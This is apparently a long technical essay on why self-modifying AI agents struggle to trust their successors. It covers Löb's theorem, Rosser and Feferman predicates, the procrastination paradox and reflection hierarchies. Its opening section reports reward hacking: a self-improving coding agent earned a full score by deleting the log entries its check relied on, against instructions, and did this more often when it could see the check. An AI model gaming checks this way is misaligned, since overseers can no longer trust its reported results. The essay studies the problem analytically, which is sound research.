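After 80 steps, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from open-source projects, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Two reduced versions of the system did worse. In one, the original agent wrote all the modifications, and the gains soon tapered off. The other had no archive, so a bad modification hampered all later ones. Some of the improvements carried over to other benchmarks and models. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which had not been used in that run. With a newer model, Claude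 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original agent.

The Löbian obstacle does not come up in this design because no agent has to vouch for its successor. A fixed procedure that the agents cannot edit runs the tests and maintains the archive, so the benchmark is what has to be trusted instead.

Zhang and colleagues also report a case in which a high score did not mean the fault was fixed. The model sometimes wrote out imaginary tool calls and results instead of using its tools. They set the system to fix this, with an automatic check that could award up to 2 points. One variant scored 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another scored the full 2 after only two modifications without fixing it, because it had removed the log entries that the check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. The check's code was hidden from the agents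 while they modified themselves. When they could see it, this kind of cheating happened more often.

Good successors can pass a benchmark, so useful work gets done, but some bad successors pass too. This is a Goodhart-style failure in a running system, and the opposite of the problem with the parent that demanded proof, which could not approve even a copy of itself.

SWE-bench Verified, the main benchmark, has since lost much of its standing. Zhang and colleagues chose it because human reviewers had filtered it for solvable problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. The faulty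 tests probably lowered scores, if anything. Exposure in training is a more serious problem, but the model stayed the same throughout the run, so memory alone doesn't explain why later agents did better than the first. The transfer to Polyglot also suggests that part of the SWE-bench gain was real, though the exact size of that gain deserves less confidence than it did in 2025.

Each new version of an agent can score higher on a benchmark than the last while being able to solve fewer of its tasks, even if nobody cheats. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* with an example of ten tasks and a time limit. The first agent can solve all ten tasks, but too slowly to meet the limit, so it scores 0. Its successor solves one task within the limit and eight too slowly, and can't solve the tenth. It scores 1, so the gate, their word for whatever accepts or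 rejects updates, accepts it. After five such rounds, the score has risen to 5, but the agent can no longer solve the other five tasks at any speed. Moser and colleagues propose occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which reveals the loss.

Later systems differ in what they measure and what they keep fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by scoring an agent together with its descendants, a group called its clade. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions other systems, including one called Hyperagents, whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. Letting a system rewrite more of its own machinery leaves less outside it to catch a bad successor.

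### What Rice's theorem adds

Another argument against verifying self-modifying systems uses Rice's theorem instead of Löb's. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies this theorem to programs that rewrite themselves.

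He represents self-modification as a computable rule Φ that turns each program into its next version, and asks which programs keep the same safety status, either safe before and after or unsafe before and after. The effect of Φ must depend only on a program's behaviour, not on how it is written. Φ must also make at least one safe program unsafe. The program that never outputs anything must count as unsafe, and Φ must leave it unsafe. Under these conditions, keeping the same safety status is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program.

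That much is correct, but two claims that Gumbau Mezquita goes on to make do not follow from it. The first is that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even given that the present version is. The second is that lasting safety can be certified only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

His own example refutes the first one. Let "safe" mean that a program halts on every input, and let Φ produce a program that can answer only on input 0 and runs forever on all others. This satisfies the theorem's conditions. But the next version is never safe, so the next step is easy to predict if we already know that the present program is safe. The only difficulty was in finding out whether the present program was safe, which the conclusion takes as known.

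The second claim fails as well. Suppose Φ chooses the next version of a program based on the program's output on input 0. If that output is even, the next version adds 2 to all the old outputs. If it is odd, the next version halts only on input 0. If there is no output, the next version never outputs anything. The theorem applies to this rule too, because a program that always outputs 1 is safe but its next version is not. But if the first program always outputs 0, the next version always outputs 2, the one after that 4, and so on. The behaviour changes at every step, and a short proof by induction shows that every version halts on every input.

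Researchers working on the Löbian obstacle had already pointed out in 2013 that an agent does not have to judge every program, because it can reject any that it doesn't understand well enough to prove things about. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem may no longer apply to a system that limits itself to a small, fixed set of permitted modifications, though such a system gives up some capacity to improve. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary models and propose building systems out of operations already proved to be aligned. Current practice is a long way from this. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that the training methods developers now use to make a system aligned by construction optimise imperfect proxies.

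Undecidability does limit an agent that demands proof, and Moser and colleagues describe exactly how. No automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. For any such gate, there is a program that runs the gate on its own code, then does badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A gate that checks proofs in a sound theory, like Schmidhuber's, never accepts a bad update, but it misses infinitely many good ones. This is partly because programs that run forever are easy to improve on, but no proof system can identify all of them.

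An agent might lose little by missing those, if enough of the improvements it cares about are easy to prove. The Löbian obstacle is a more serious problem because it rules out a successor that the parent understands completely. The parent can read every line of its own code and prove what a copy would do with a valid proof, but it cannot prove that the copy's conclusions would be true.

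## Untrustworthy systems that meet the formal statement

Löb's theorem keeps good agents from proving that they never prove falsehoods. A second problem is that an untrustworthy system can satisfy some version of the formal statement.

### A consistent theory with a false axiom

A parent that accepts any successor whose theory is consistent would accept a successor whose theory is U, which is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent.

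U proves that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. For each particular number, U also proves by calculation that this number does not encode one. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) shows that all these claims can stand together without contradiction. A proof is finite, so it can rule out only finitely many numbers in this way, and that never conflicts with the claim that there is a suitable number further on. Logicians call a theory of this kind ω-inconsistent, and the blog post *A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency* (2024) explains the term using the same example.

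An agent that reasons in U will make bad decisions. Suppose its default action earns $1, and its suggester proposes starting a program that checks 0, 1, 2, … until it finds a number that encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, then pays out $100. U proves that the program will finish, so the verifier accepts the proposal. If PA is consistent, the program runs forever and the agent earns nothing.

If a consistent theory that includes PA proves that every number passes some mechanical check, then every number does pass. If one failed, PA could prove the failure by calculation, and the theory would be inconsistent. So U is reliable when it proves that a program never outputs a number above 80, but not when it proves that a search will eventually succeed.

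Consistency passes the first test as a condition on successors, since every sound theory is consistent and a parent with a stronger theory can sometimes prove a successor's consistency. It fails the second because U is also consistent. U contains PA, so any proof that U is consistent also shows that PA is consistent, which refutes U's extra axiom. A parent that checks only for consistency could therefore approve U despite having a proof that one of U's axioms is false.

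### Rosser's rule for conflicting proofs

A theory of ordinary strength can prove the standard statement of its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. But a designer can change what "provable" means in that statement. J. Barkley Rosser introduced a suitable predicate in 1936 to weaken an assumption in Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. A sentence φ is Rosser-provable in T, written □ᴿφ, if some number y encodes a proof of φ and no number up to y encodes a proof of ¬φ. If T proves both φ and ¬φ, only the proof with the smaller number counts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes, the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the provable ones if T is consistent, because no sentence then has both a proof and a refutation.

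With this predicate, PA can prove the "consistency" of T, where T is PA or any consistent extension of it:

1. T proves 0 ≠ 1. Let k be the smallest number that encodes a proof of it.
2. A proof of 0 = 1 counts only if its number is below k.
3. There are finitely many numbers below k. PA checks each one and finds no proof of 0 = 1.
4. So PA proves ¬□ᴿ⊥.

*Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi, 2019) gives the general rule that if T refutes a sentence, PA proves that the sentence is not Rosser-provable.

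The only evidence for ¬□ᴿ⊥ is the check in step 3. The sentence amounts to the claim that no proof of 0 = 1 has a number below k, where k is the number of a very easy proof. If the shortest contradiction in T were a billion pages long, the check would still succeed and PA would still prove the sentence.

Another way to state consistency is that T never proves both a sentence and its negation. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) points out that every theory, consistent or not, is "consistent" in this sense if "proves" has Rosser's meaning. One of the two proofs always has the smaller number, and Rosser's rule discards the other. (Kurahashi's paper shows that this needs a small repair. The rule sets a proof of ¬φ against proofs of ¬¬φ, so the definition has to treat ¬¬φ and φ as the same sentence.)

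By Löb's theorem, □ᴿ must violate at least one of the three derivability conditions. It satisfies D1, because when T is consistent and proves φ, PA can check that no refutation of φ has a smaller number than the proof. D2 can fail because combining proofs of φ → ψ and φ gives a longer proof of ψ, and a refutation of ψ might have a smaller number than that proof. D3 can fail because a refutation of □ᴿφ might likewise have a smaller number than a proof of □ᴿφ. A consistent theory has no such refutations, but T cannot rule them out because it cannot prove its own consistency.

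The order of the proofs in the numbering determines which condition fails. Kurahashi lists results by several logicians who constructed Rosser predicates that satisfy only D2, only D3, or neither. No Rosser predicate satisfies both, because T proves ¬□ᴿ⊥ and could not do so if both conditions held.

Andrzej Mostowski found an even simpler trick, which Kurahashi also describes. A number counts as a proof of φ only if it does not also encode a proof of a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1. It is then a truth of logic that 0 = 1 has no proof of this kind. The predicate keeps D1 and D3 but loses D2. The trick resembles what the coding agent did when it removed the log entries its check relied on.

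### Feferman's list of axioms

Solomon Feferman (1960) kept the definition of a proof and changed the description of the axioms. *Feferman Interpretability* (Joosten, Mikec and Visser, 2024) sets out his construction. Each axiom of T has a code number, and T_x is the theory whose axioms are those numbered up to x. Feferman's list includes the axiom numbered x only if T_x is consistent. If T is consistent, every T_x is too, so the list contains exactly the axioms of T and yields the same theorems.

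PA proves that nobody can derive 0 = 1 from this list:

1. Suppose there is such a derivation. It is finite, so it uses finitely many axioms. Let x be the largest of their numbers.
2. All the axioms it uses belong to T_x, so T_x is inconsistent.
3. But axiom x is on the list, so T_x is consistent, which is a contradiction.

(A derivation that used no axioms would make bare logic prove 0 = 1, and PA can rule that out separately.)

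The argument does not depend on T being consistent. If T were inconsistent, the list would stop before the axiom that would make the list inconsistent, and the axioms already on it would be consistent.

Kurahashi notes that this predicate satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3. D1 holds for PA because, for any particular x, PA can prove that its axioms up to x are consistent, so it can prove that each of its axioms is on the list. D3 would require getting from the assumption that a derivation from the list exists to a proof that one exists. This works for ordinary provability because a derivation can be checked by a finite calculation. But an axiom belongs on Feferman's list only if no number encodes a contradiction in T_x, and no finite calculation can establish that by checking the numbers one by one.

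For the same reason, a successor's verifier could not simply look up axioms on Feferman's list. It would use the ordinary list, and if T were inconsistent it would accept proofs of anything. PA's proof would still be correct, but it would be about a list that the verifier doesn't use.

The ordinary, Rosser and Feferman predicates can disagree about a sentence only if T is inconsistent, which is the possibility that a consistency proof should rule out. The reworded statements therefore pass the first test, because good theories can prove them, but fail the second, because inconsistent theories can prove them too.

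### What rewording cannot supply

They also fail the third test. A parent needs the whole soundness schema to rely on its successor's proofs, but a consistent theory cannot prove that schema for the new predicate either.

Let P be any predicate that satisfies D1, as Rosser's and Feferman's both do. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence K for which T proves

K ↔ ¬P(K).

Suppose T also proves P(K) → K. Since K implies ¬P(K), T proves P(K) → ¬P(K), and therefore ¬P(K), and hence K. By D1, T then proves P(K), which contradicts ¬P(K). A consistent theory therefore can't prove this instance. Giving up D2 or D3 makes a consistency statement provable, but it doesn't make the schema provable.

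Rosser's predicate gives the agent more instances of reflection than ordinary provability does. In the task with two registers, T refutes φ(3, 5), the claim that 3 and 5 are the right pair. By Kurahashi's rule, PA then proves that φ(3, 5) is not Rosser-provable, and □ᴿφ(3, 5) → φ(3, 5) follows. Going one pair at a time, a parent could approve a successor that acts only on Rosser-proofs. But for each wrong pair, the parent would have to find a refutation and check every smaller number for a proof that the pair is right, which amounts to working out the answer itself.

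### Whether these predicates still mean "provable"

Someone might object that Rosser's and Feferman's constructions do not express PA's consistency, so PA has not proved its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia follows Feferman in calling Gödel's second theorem "intensional". A formula can be true of exactly the right sentences and still fall outside the theorem because of how it describes them.

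In 1986 the philosopher Michael Detlefsen used this to argue that, to conclude that a theory cannot prove its own consistency, one must show that it cannot prove any formula that could reasonably be said to express its consistency. The usual reply is that a predicate can mean "provable" only if it satisfies D1, D2 and D3, which disqualifies both Rosser's and Feferman's. Grabmayr gives this reply in *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (2018), though he reports that Detlefsen rejected it and that the status of the conditions remains contentious. The conditions also depend on an arbitrary choice of code numbers, and Grabmayr proves that the theorem holds for every acceptable choice, where acceptable numberings must at least be computable.

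The three conditions don't guarantee that a predicate means "provable", since predicates that have nothing to do with proof can satisfy them. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* adds the requirement that the predicate be true of exactly the theorems. Feferman instead proposed restricting the description of the axioms to the form "there is a number that passes such-and-such a mechanical check", which excludes his own trick list.

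These restrictions seem reasonable, but a designer doesn't need to settle what "provable" means. Even if Rosser's predicate counted as a provability predicate, a proof of ¬□ᴿ⊥ would not be evidence that T is consistent.

A newer dispute is over what "consistency" means. Sergei Artemov argued in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that PA can prove its own consistency as a property of derivations, taken one at a time, though it cannot prove the single sentence ¬□⊥. Grobner extends this to set theory and distinguishes two ways of doing it. Both use a procedure that takes any number n and produces a proof in T that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1.

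The simpler version uses the argument by which PA comes close to proving its own consistency. Either a calculation shows that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T, or T is inconsistent and proves everything. This argument also works for inconsistent theories. The better version picks out the finitely many axioms used in the alleged derivation, produces T's proof that they are consistent, and concludes that the derivation cannot end in 0 = 1.

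That is a more serious piece of checking, though it relies on T's own proof that those axioms are consistent, and an inconsistent T would prove that too. Nor does it help the parent, which needs one statement covering every proof the successor might find. Grobner agrees that the procedure does not yield such a statement. (Some very weak theories do prove their own consistency in a natural wording, as *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) shows, but they fall outside the class to which Gödel's theorem applies.)

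### A prover that proves nothing

A successor whose verifier rejects every proof never proves a falsehood, because it proves nothing. For this system, □φ is false for every φ, so □φ → φ is always true. The parent can establish this by reading one line of code. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the parent is reasoning about a different system, one that does not satisfy D1.

So a parent that insists on provable soundness can approve the silent prover as its successor, even though it cannot approve a copy of itself. The silent prover always takes the default action, so it is harmless if the default is harmless. "Never proves a falsehood" passes the first two tests here, since good agents satisfy it and the silent prover does no worse than the default. It fails the third because it does not require the successor to be useful.

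Completely silent systems are easy to spot, but any system that may decline to answer can avoid errors by declining more often. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 FORC conference, prove that under certain definitions some silence is unavoidable. In their definitions,

- a system is accurate if it answers each instance of a task correctly or abstains,
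- a group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate, and
- a system reasons at human level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has some chance of solving it too.

A system that always abstains counts as accurate. The theorem is that no system that is both accurate and trusted reasons at human level.

Panigrahy and Sharan's main example is a system A that judges whether programs halt on every input, answering "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". They construct a program G that takes as input another program P and a trace, a step-by-step record of A's work on P. G checks whether the trace is genuine and ends with the verdict "well-behaved". If it fails either check, G stops; otherwise G runs P on the same pair, P and the trace, and returns something different from what P returns.

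If A is accurate, G always halts, because checking the trace takes finitely many steps and G runs P only when A has correctly judged that P halts on every input. But an accurate A can never call G well-behaved. If it did, someone could feed G its own code and the trace of that verdict. G would then have to run itself on this same input and return something different from its own result. This is impossible, so G would run for ever and the verdict would be false. "Not well-behaved" would also be false, since G always halts, so A has to abstain. Yet anyone who trusts A has a short proof that G halts.

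This proof works only because of how Panigrahy and Sharan define trust. People can prove outright only that if A is accurate, then G halts, and A may be able to prove that too. People can go on to conclude that G halts because trusting A lets them assume it is accurate, and Panigrahy and Sharan's definition counts the result as a provably correct solution. If A assumed its own accuracy and output the same conclusion, that output would make the assumption false. People have this advantage because they reason about A from outside. If someone wrote a person's reasoning down as a program, that person would face a version of G built from the program. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior. They also allow that trust can be mistaken, so a system can be "trusted" in their sense without being trustworthy.

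The definition of human-level reasoning is so demanding that a system that solved every problem anyone cared about but abstained on G would not meet it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. Training A to recognise G doesn't help for long, because the improved system has its own G.

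The problem remains under a looser definition of accuracy. In one variant, the system may answer at random, as long as its probability of answering "halts" is within 0.25 of the true probability of halting. If the system always finishes, it must always abstain on some program that halts with probability at least 0.99. The problem also arises in finite searches. Another version asks whether one point in a finite network can be reached from another. For a network of size N, there is an instance with a short proof of "not reachable" on which an accurate, trusted system must abstain unless it runs for nearly N steps.

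### Where Goodhart's law applies

The comparison with Goodhart's law fits best when someone searches for a way to meet the condition. Imagine a program that looks for a provable formula shaped like a consistency statement. Gödel's theorem prevents it from proving the standard one, and Mostowski's formula has about the easiest proof of the rest. A parent that tries successors until it can prove one of them sound will likewise find the silent prover early, because its soundness takes one line to prove. A suggester rewarded for getting proposals accepted would do better with U than with PA, since U proves everything PA does and more. In each case, selection favours whatever meets the condition most easily. The logicians who found these predicates were not trying to cheat a test, but the predicates would be just as useful for that purpose.

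Löb's theorem prevents an agent with true axioms from proving the schema even for one honest copy of itself. The theorem involves no selection, so searching less hard or removing every incentive to cheat would make no difference.

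## What happens when self-trust is added as an axiom

An agent that cannot prove its theory sound could assume that it is sound. If the theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), adding the soundness schema for PA as new axioms gives a larger theory that is sound if PA is. The new axioms apply only to PA, so an agent that reasons in the larger theory can use them to approve a successor that reasons in PA, but not a copy of itself. To approve a copy, it needs axioms that assert the soundness of the theory containing them.

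### A theory whose axioms say that it is sound

Call this theory PA\*. Its axioms are the axioms of PA together with

□\*φ → φ

for every sentence φ, where □\* means "provable in PA\*". The definition looks circular, because nobody can write down the new axioms without a formula for provability in PA\*, and nobody can write that formula without describing the axioms.

The diagonal lemma avoids this problem. A program that prints the axioms of PA\* can first obtain its own code number, p, by the same trick that let Löb's sentence L refer to itself. It then prints the axioms of PA and, for each φ, the sentence "if φ follows from what program number p prints, then φ". A computer can tell whether any given sentence is on this list, so PA\* is a theory in the ordinary sense. Fallenstein and Soares use the same idea, but they build their theory on ZFC and use a stronger form of self-trust called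 uniform reflection.

PA\* is inconsistent. When φ is ⊥, the new axiom is the statement that PA\* is consistent, so PA\* proves its own consistency in one line. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that. "PA is sound" remains true after someone adds it to PA because it is still a claim about PA, whereas adding the axioms of PA\* changes the theory they describe.

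Although some circular definitions have several solutions, no consistent theory fits the description of PA\*. Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that if PA can verify that two theories both fit a description of this kind, then they prove exactly the same sentences. A theory whose only axiom is a contradiction fits the description of PA\*, because it proves everything and so does PA plus the claim that this theory is sound. Every other theory that fits the description must therefore prove everything too.

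The result depends on a computer being able to recognise the axioms. *A classification of incompleteness statements* describes sound theories that prove their own soundness for a large class of sentences, but whose axioms are much harder to identify. The construction resembles Feferman's list. It starts from a suitable sound theory and lists each of that theory's axioms only if the theory is sound for that class of sentences. If the original theory is sound for them, the new list contains all its axioms. If not, the list is empty, which leaves only logic, and logic alone proves nothing false. Either way the new theory is sound for those sentences, and it can prove this by the same argument. An agent's verifier could not use such a list, because to find out whether an axiom was on it, the verifier would first have to find out whether the original theory was sound.

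### What an inconsistent verifier accepts

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, but some contradictions are too hard for any suggester to find. The one in PA\* is easy to find. Let φ be the false statement from the two-register task, that 3 + 5 = 8 and 3 × 5 = 12. The proof of Löb's theorem assumes □φ → φ on line 8, and PA\* has this as an axiom. The rest of the proof goes through as before and ends with φ.

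The suggester can justify any action in the same way, including one that destroys the agent or loses all its money, and the verifier will accept the proof because it is valid. The agent's safety then depends entirely on the suggester, which nobody fully trusted.

The new axioms let the agent approve a copy of itself, as intended, but they also let it approve any other successor just as easily.

### The button

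Fallenstein and Soares tell a story in which too much self-trust leads to a bad decision and formal proofs play no part. They use it to answer the concern that the problem might be just a quirk of formal logic, since Gödel's and Löb's theorems depend on details of how proofs work.

An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same, and at the next step it finds itself in exactly the same situation. The agent reasons as follows:

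1. Suppose I do nothing now.
2. At the next step I will either press the button or have found an argument that it will get pressed even if I wait again.
3. In the first case, the button gets pressed. In the second case it does too, because my arguments are sound.
4. So there is no harm in doing nothing now.

The agent does nothing. At the next step nothing has changed, so it reasons the same way and does nothing again, and it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares named this the procrastination paradox, by analogy with a person who always plans to do some piece of work later.

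The mistake is in the third line, where the agent accepts its successor's conclusion as true without seeing what supports it. The successor's conclusion rests on its trust in the next agent, and so on without end, so no agent in the series has any evidence of an actual press. The argument needs no axioms, provability predicate or code numbers. It applies to any agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough, so the paradox could reappear in a system that uses probabilities. The paradox also causes trouble for infinite sequences of theories.

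The paradox also depends on the goal having no deadline. If the button had to be pressed by step 100, the agent at step 100 would have no successor to rely on and would press it. The agent at step 99 could then safely wait, and so could all the earlier ones. The paradox also disappears if delay makes pressing the button less valuable. If each step of delay reduces the value by 10 per cent, waiting one step is worth at most 0.9 times as much as pressing now, so an argument that some agent will eventually press the button does not show that waiting is as good.

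### The button in the suggester-verifier agent

The story becomes a formal proof when the agent has a suggester and a verifier. There is only one possible observation, o, and there are two actions, press and wait. The default f(o) is to press. Write s(o) for what the agent actually does when it observes o. Waiting leaves the code unchanged, so s(o) is also what the agent will do at the next step. Fallenstein and Soares set the utilities like this:

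EU(o, press) = 1
EU(o, wait) = EU(o, s(o)).

The second equation makes waiting worth exactly as much as whatever the agent does next. To get the agent to wait, the suggester has to prove that EU(o, wait) ≥ EU(o, press). In a theory T that contains the axiom of self-trust, the proof goes as follows.

| Step | Theorem of T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either s(o) is press, or T proves EU(o, s(o)) ≥ EU(o, press) | The agent's code |
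| 2 | If s(o) is press, then EU(o, s(o)) ≥ EU(o, press) | The two sides are equal |
| 3 | If T proves EU(o, s(o)) ≥ EU(o, press), then it is true | The axiom of self-trust |
| 4 | EU(o, s(o)) ≥ EU(o, press) | Steps 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | EU(o, wait) ≥ EU(o, press) | Step 4 and the equation for waiting |

Each step of the proof matches a part of the informal argument, and step 3 is where the agent relies on its successor. If the suggester offers this proof, the verifier accepts it and the agent waits, now and at every later time step.

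Since the agent always waits, s(o) is wait, and the equation for waiting becomes

EU(o, wait) = EU(o, wait).

Every number satisfies this equation. The value should be 0, because nobody ever presses the button, but the equation also allows 1. It defines the value of waiting by what comes next, and if what comes next is always more waiting, no press ever fixes the value. The conclusion that waiting is worth at least 1 is therefore false, but it is consistent with the equation.

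A designer could remove the gap by adding that waiting for ever is worth 0, but this exposes the contradiction in T without fixing the agent. The suggester is an ordinary deterministic program, so T can prove what each step of the agent's code does, and hence that s(o) is wait. Since nothing changes from one step to the next, T can also prove that the agent never presses the button, and so that EU(o, wait) = 0. But T has already proved that EU(o, wait) ≥ 1. This is a second proof that theories like T are inconsistent, and it does not use Gödel's theorem.

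### Why an agent that uses ZFC presses the button

If the agent instead reasons in plain ZFC, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent, the proof fails at step 3 because ZFC has no axiom of self-trust. The suggester has nothing valid to offer, so the agent takes its default action and presses the button.

If waiting for ever is worth 0 and ZFC is consistent, the suggester cannot find another proof in favour of waiting. Suppose it offered a valid proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. The agent would then wait at every step, and one could prove this in ZFC by running the code. ZFC would therefore also prove that waiting is worth 0, which contradicts the suggester's proof.

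In this case the Löbian obstacle leads the agent to do the right thing, and Fallenstein and Soares describe it as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. The inference it blocks here has the same form as the one an agent would use to approve a good copy of itself. In both cases the agent goes from "my successor has proved that this is at least as good" to "this is at least as good". The schema □φ → φ allows this step whether the successor will do the work or leave it to someone else. Any way round the obstacle therefore has to allow the step for the first kind of successor but not the second, and simply adding trust back allows it for both.

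### An endless list of theories

The trouble may be only that PA\* refers to itself. An alternative is to give each agent in a line of successors its own theory. The first agent reasons in T₀, which proves that T₁ is sound, the second reasons in T₁, which proves that T₂ is sound, and so on forever. No theory has to prove anything about its own soundness, and every agent can approve the next.

In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem that he credits to Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. The theorem says that if every theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models. MIRI announced the note and six other short write-ups in *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), after a workshop that December.

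A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. The standard model of PA is the ordinary whole numbers. A nonstandard model contains these plus extra "numbers" that come after all of them. If a theory has only nonstandard models, at least one of its axioms is false of the ordinary whole numbers, so the theory is unsound. Each theory on the list proves that the next one is sound, and all of these claims are therefore false.

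Yudkowsky calls the result the Procrastination Theorem, and the button shows why it holds. Suppose agent n reasons in Tₙ and gets one chance to press the button, at step n. It presses unless Tₙ proves that some later agent will press. In symbols, with □ₙ for provability in Tₙ,

Press(n) ↔ ¬□ₙ(there is an m > n such that Press(m)).

The formula Press appears on both sides, but the diagonal lemma guarantees that there is a formula for which PA proves this equivalence for every n. Then:

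1. Tₙ proves that if agent n + 1 presses, some agent after n presses.
2. Tₙ also proves that if agent n + 1 does not press, Tₙ₊₁ proves that some agent after n + 1 presses. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, it follows in Tₙ that some agent after n + 1 does press.
3. So Tₙ proves that some agent after n presses.
4. This is true for every n, so every agent has a proof that excuses it, and nobody presses.
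5. The sentence that Tₙ proves in step 3 is therefore false.

The formula Press must refer to Tₘ for every m at once, so the argument requires a single formula of arithmetic that describes the whole list. Such a formula exists whenever a computer can generate the list, and agents that write their successors' code could hardly use a list that no computer can generate.

The theories on the list need not be inconsistent. For each particular agent, such as agent 50, Tₙ can prove that the agent does not press by verifying the proof that allows it not to. Tₙ can still prove that some later agent presses, just as the theory U proves that PA is inconsistent while ruling out every particular number as the code of a contradiction. In a nonstandard model, the agent that presses comes at a step beyond all the ordinary whole numbers.

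Stephen Yablo devised a similar paradox in which no sentence refers to itself. Imagine an endless list of sentences, each saying that all the later ones are untrue. If one of them were true, all the later ones would be untrue. But then what the next sentence says would hold, which would make it true. So none of them is true. But in that case what each sentence says about the later ones is correct, which makes it true. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* compares this paradox to an endless list of languages, each able to describe truth in the languages after it. The paper predicts a similar contradiction there, but instead of deriving it, shows that the construction would also yield a list of theories that each prove the next one sound.

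### Inconsistent lists and consistent ones

The simplest way to build the list is to let each Tₙ be just PA plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. Stiennon calls this the naive waterfall and shows that it is inconsistent, which is worse than the theorem requires. One proof uses Löb's theorem. Let W be the sentence "for every n, Tₙ is inconsistent", and suppose PA proves W. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, because that is one of its axioms. Every Tₙ is therefore inconsistent, so W is true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □W → W. By Löb's theorem, PA proves W, and since PA is sound, W is true.

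The argument works only if PA can prove that every theory on the list proves the next one consistent. A list can escape the argument if each theory proves the next one consistent but PA cannot prove that they all do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found such a list. Fallenstein (2013) notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that their theories are consistent but unsound.

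How much this matters depends on the agent's goal. One can reasonably doubt that any real machine will face an infinite series of chances to press a button, and the mathematics partly supports that doubt. If the goal is for someone to press the button within the first 100 steps, and a calculation can settle whether that happens, an agent that uses one of the consistent theories will not wrongly conclude that the button will be pressed in time. Like U, these theories are reliable when they prove that something will never happen, but not when they prove that something will happen with no limit on when, such as that the successors will eventually finish a task.

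The false sentence in the theorem is such a promise, and the proof depends on each theory applying the soundness of the next to promises of this kind. Fallenstein avoids the theorem with a list of sound theories that assert each other's soundness only for sentences stating that every number passes some mechanical check.

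## Chains of theories that trust one another

The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent and its successor reason in the same theory. If the successor's theory is weaker, the agent's theory can include the claim that the successor's theory is sound without contradiction. The simplest way around the obstacle is therefore to let each agent approve only successors with weaker theories.

Let T be a theory such as PA or ZFC. The theory T+1 is T plus uniform reflection for T, T+2 is T+1 plus uniform reflection for T+1, and so on. If T is sound, all these theories are sound too. Fallenstein and Soares build their levels on ZFC and note that every level is consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists.

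Suppose the suggester-verifier agent reasons in T+7 and its suggester proposes a successor of the same design that reasons in T+6. To approve the successor, the agent must infer that an action does at least as well as the default from the fact that the successor's theory proves it does. This inference failed for an exact copy, but for T+6 it follows from an axiom of T+7, so the agent can finish the proof and install the successor. The successor can then install an agent that reasons in T+5, and so on until the seventh rewrite produces an agent that reasons in T itself. That agent can still take other actions, but it cannot justify an eighth rewrite in this way because the chain has no theory weaker than T.

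A designer could instead start at level 10¹², so that an agent that rewrote itself once a second would take about 30,000 years to run out. But each generation would still reason in a weaker theory than the last, even though rewrites are usually meant to improve the agent. An agent with limited levels also has a reason to skip small improvements and save its levels for larger ones. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this solution satisfactory and offer it mainly as a pointer to better ones.

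### Levels beyond the finite ones

Ordinals continue the whole numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2, … is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on, and later by ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. The theory T+ω has all the axioms of T+1, T+2 and every other finite level. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) give the general rule for one kind of reflection, which is that the theory at any level contains T and the reflection axioms for every lower level.

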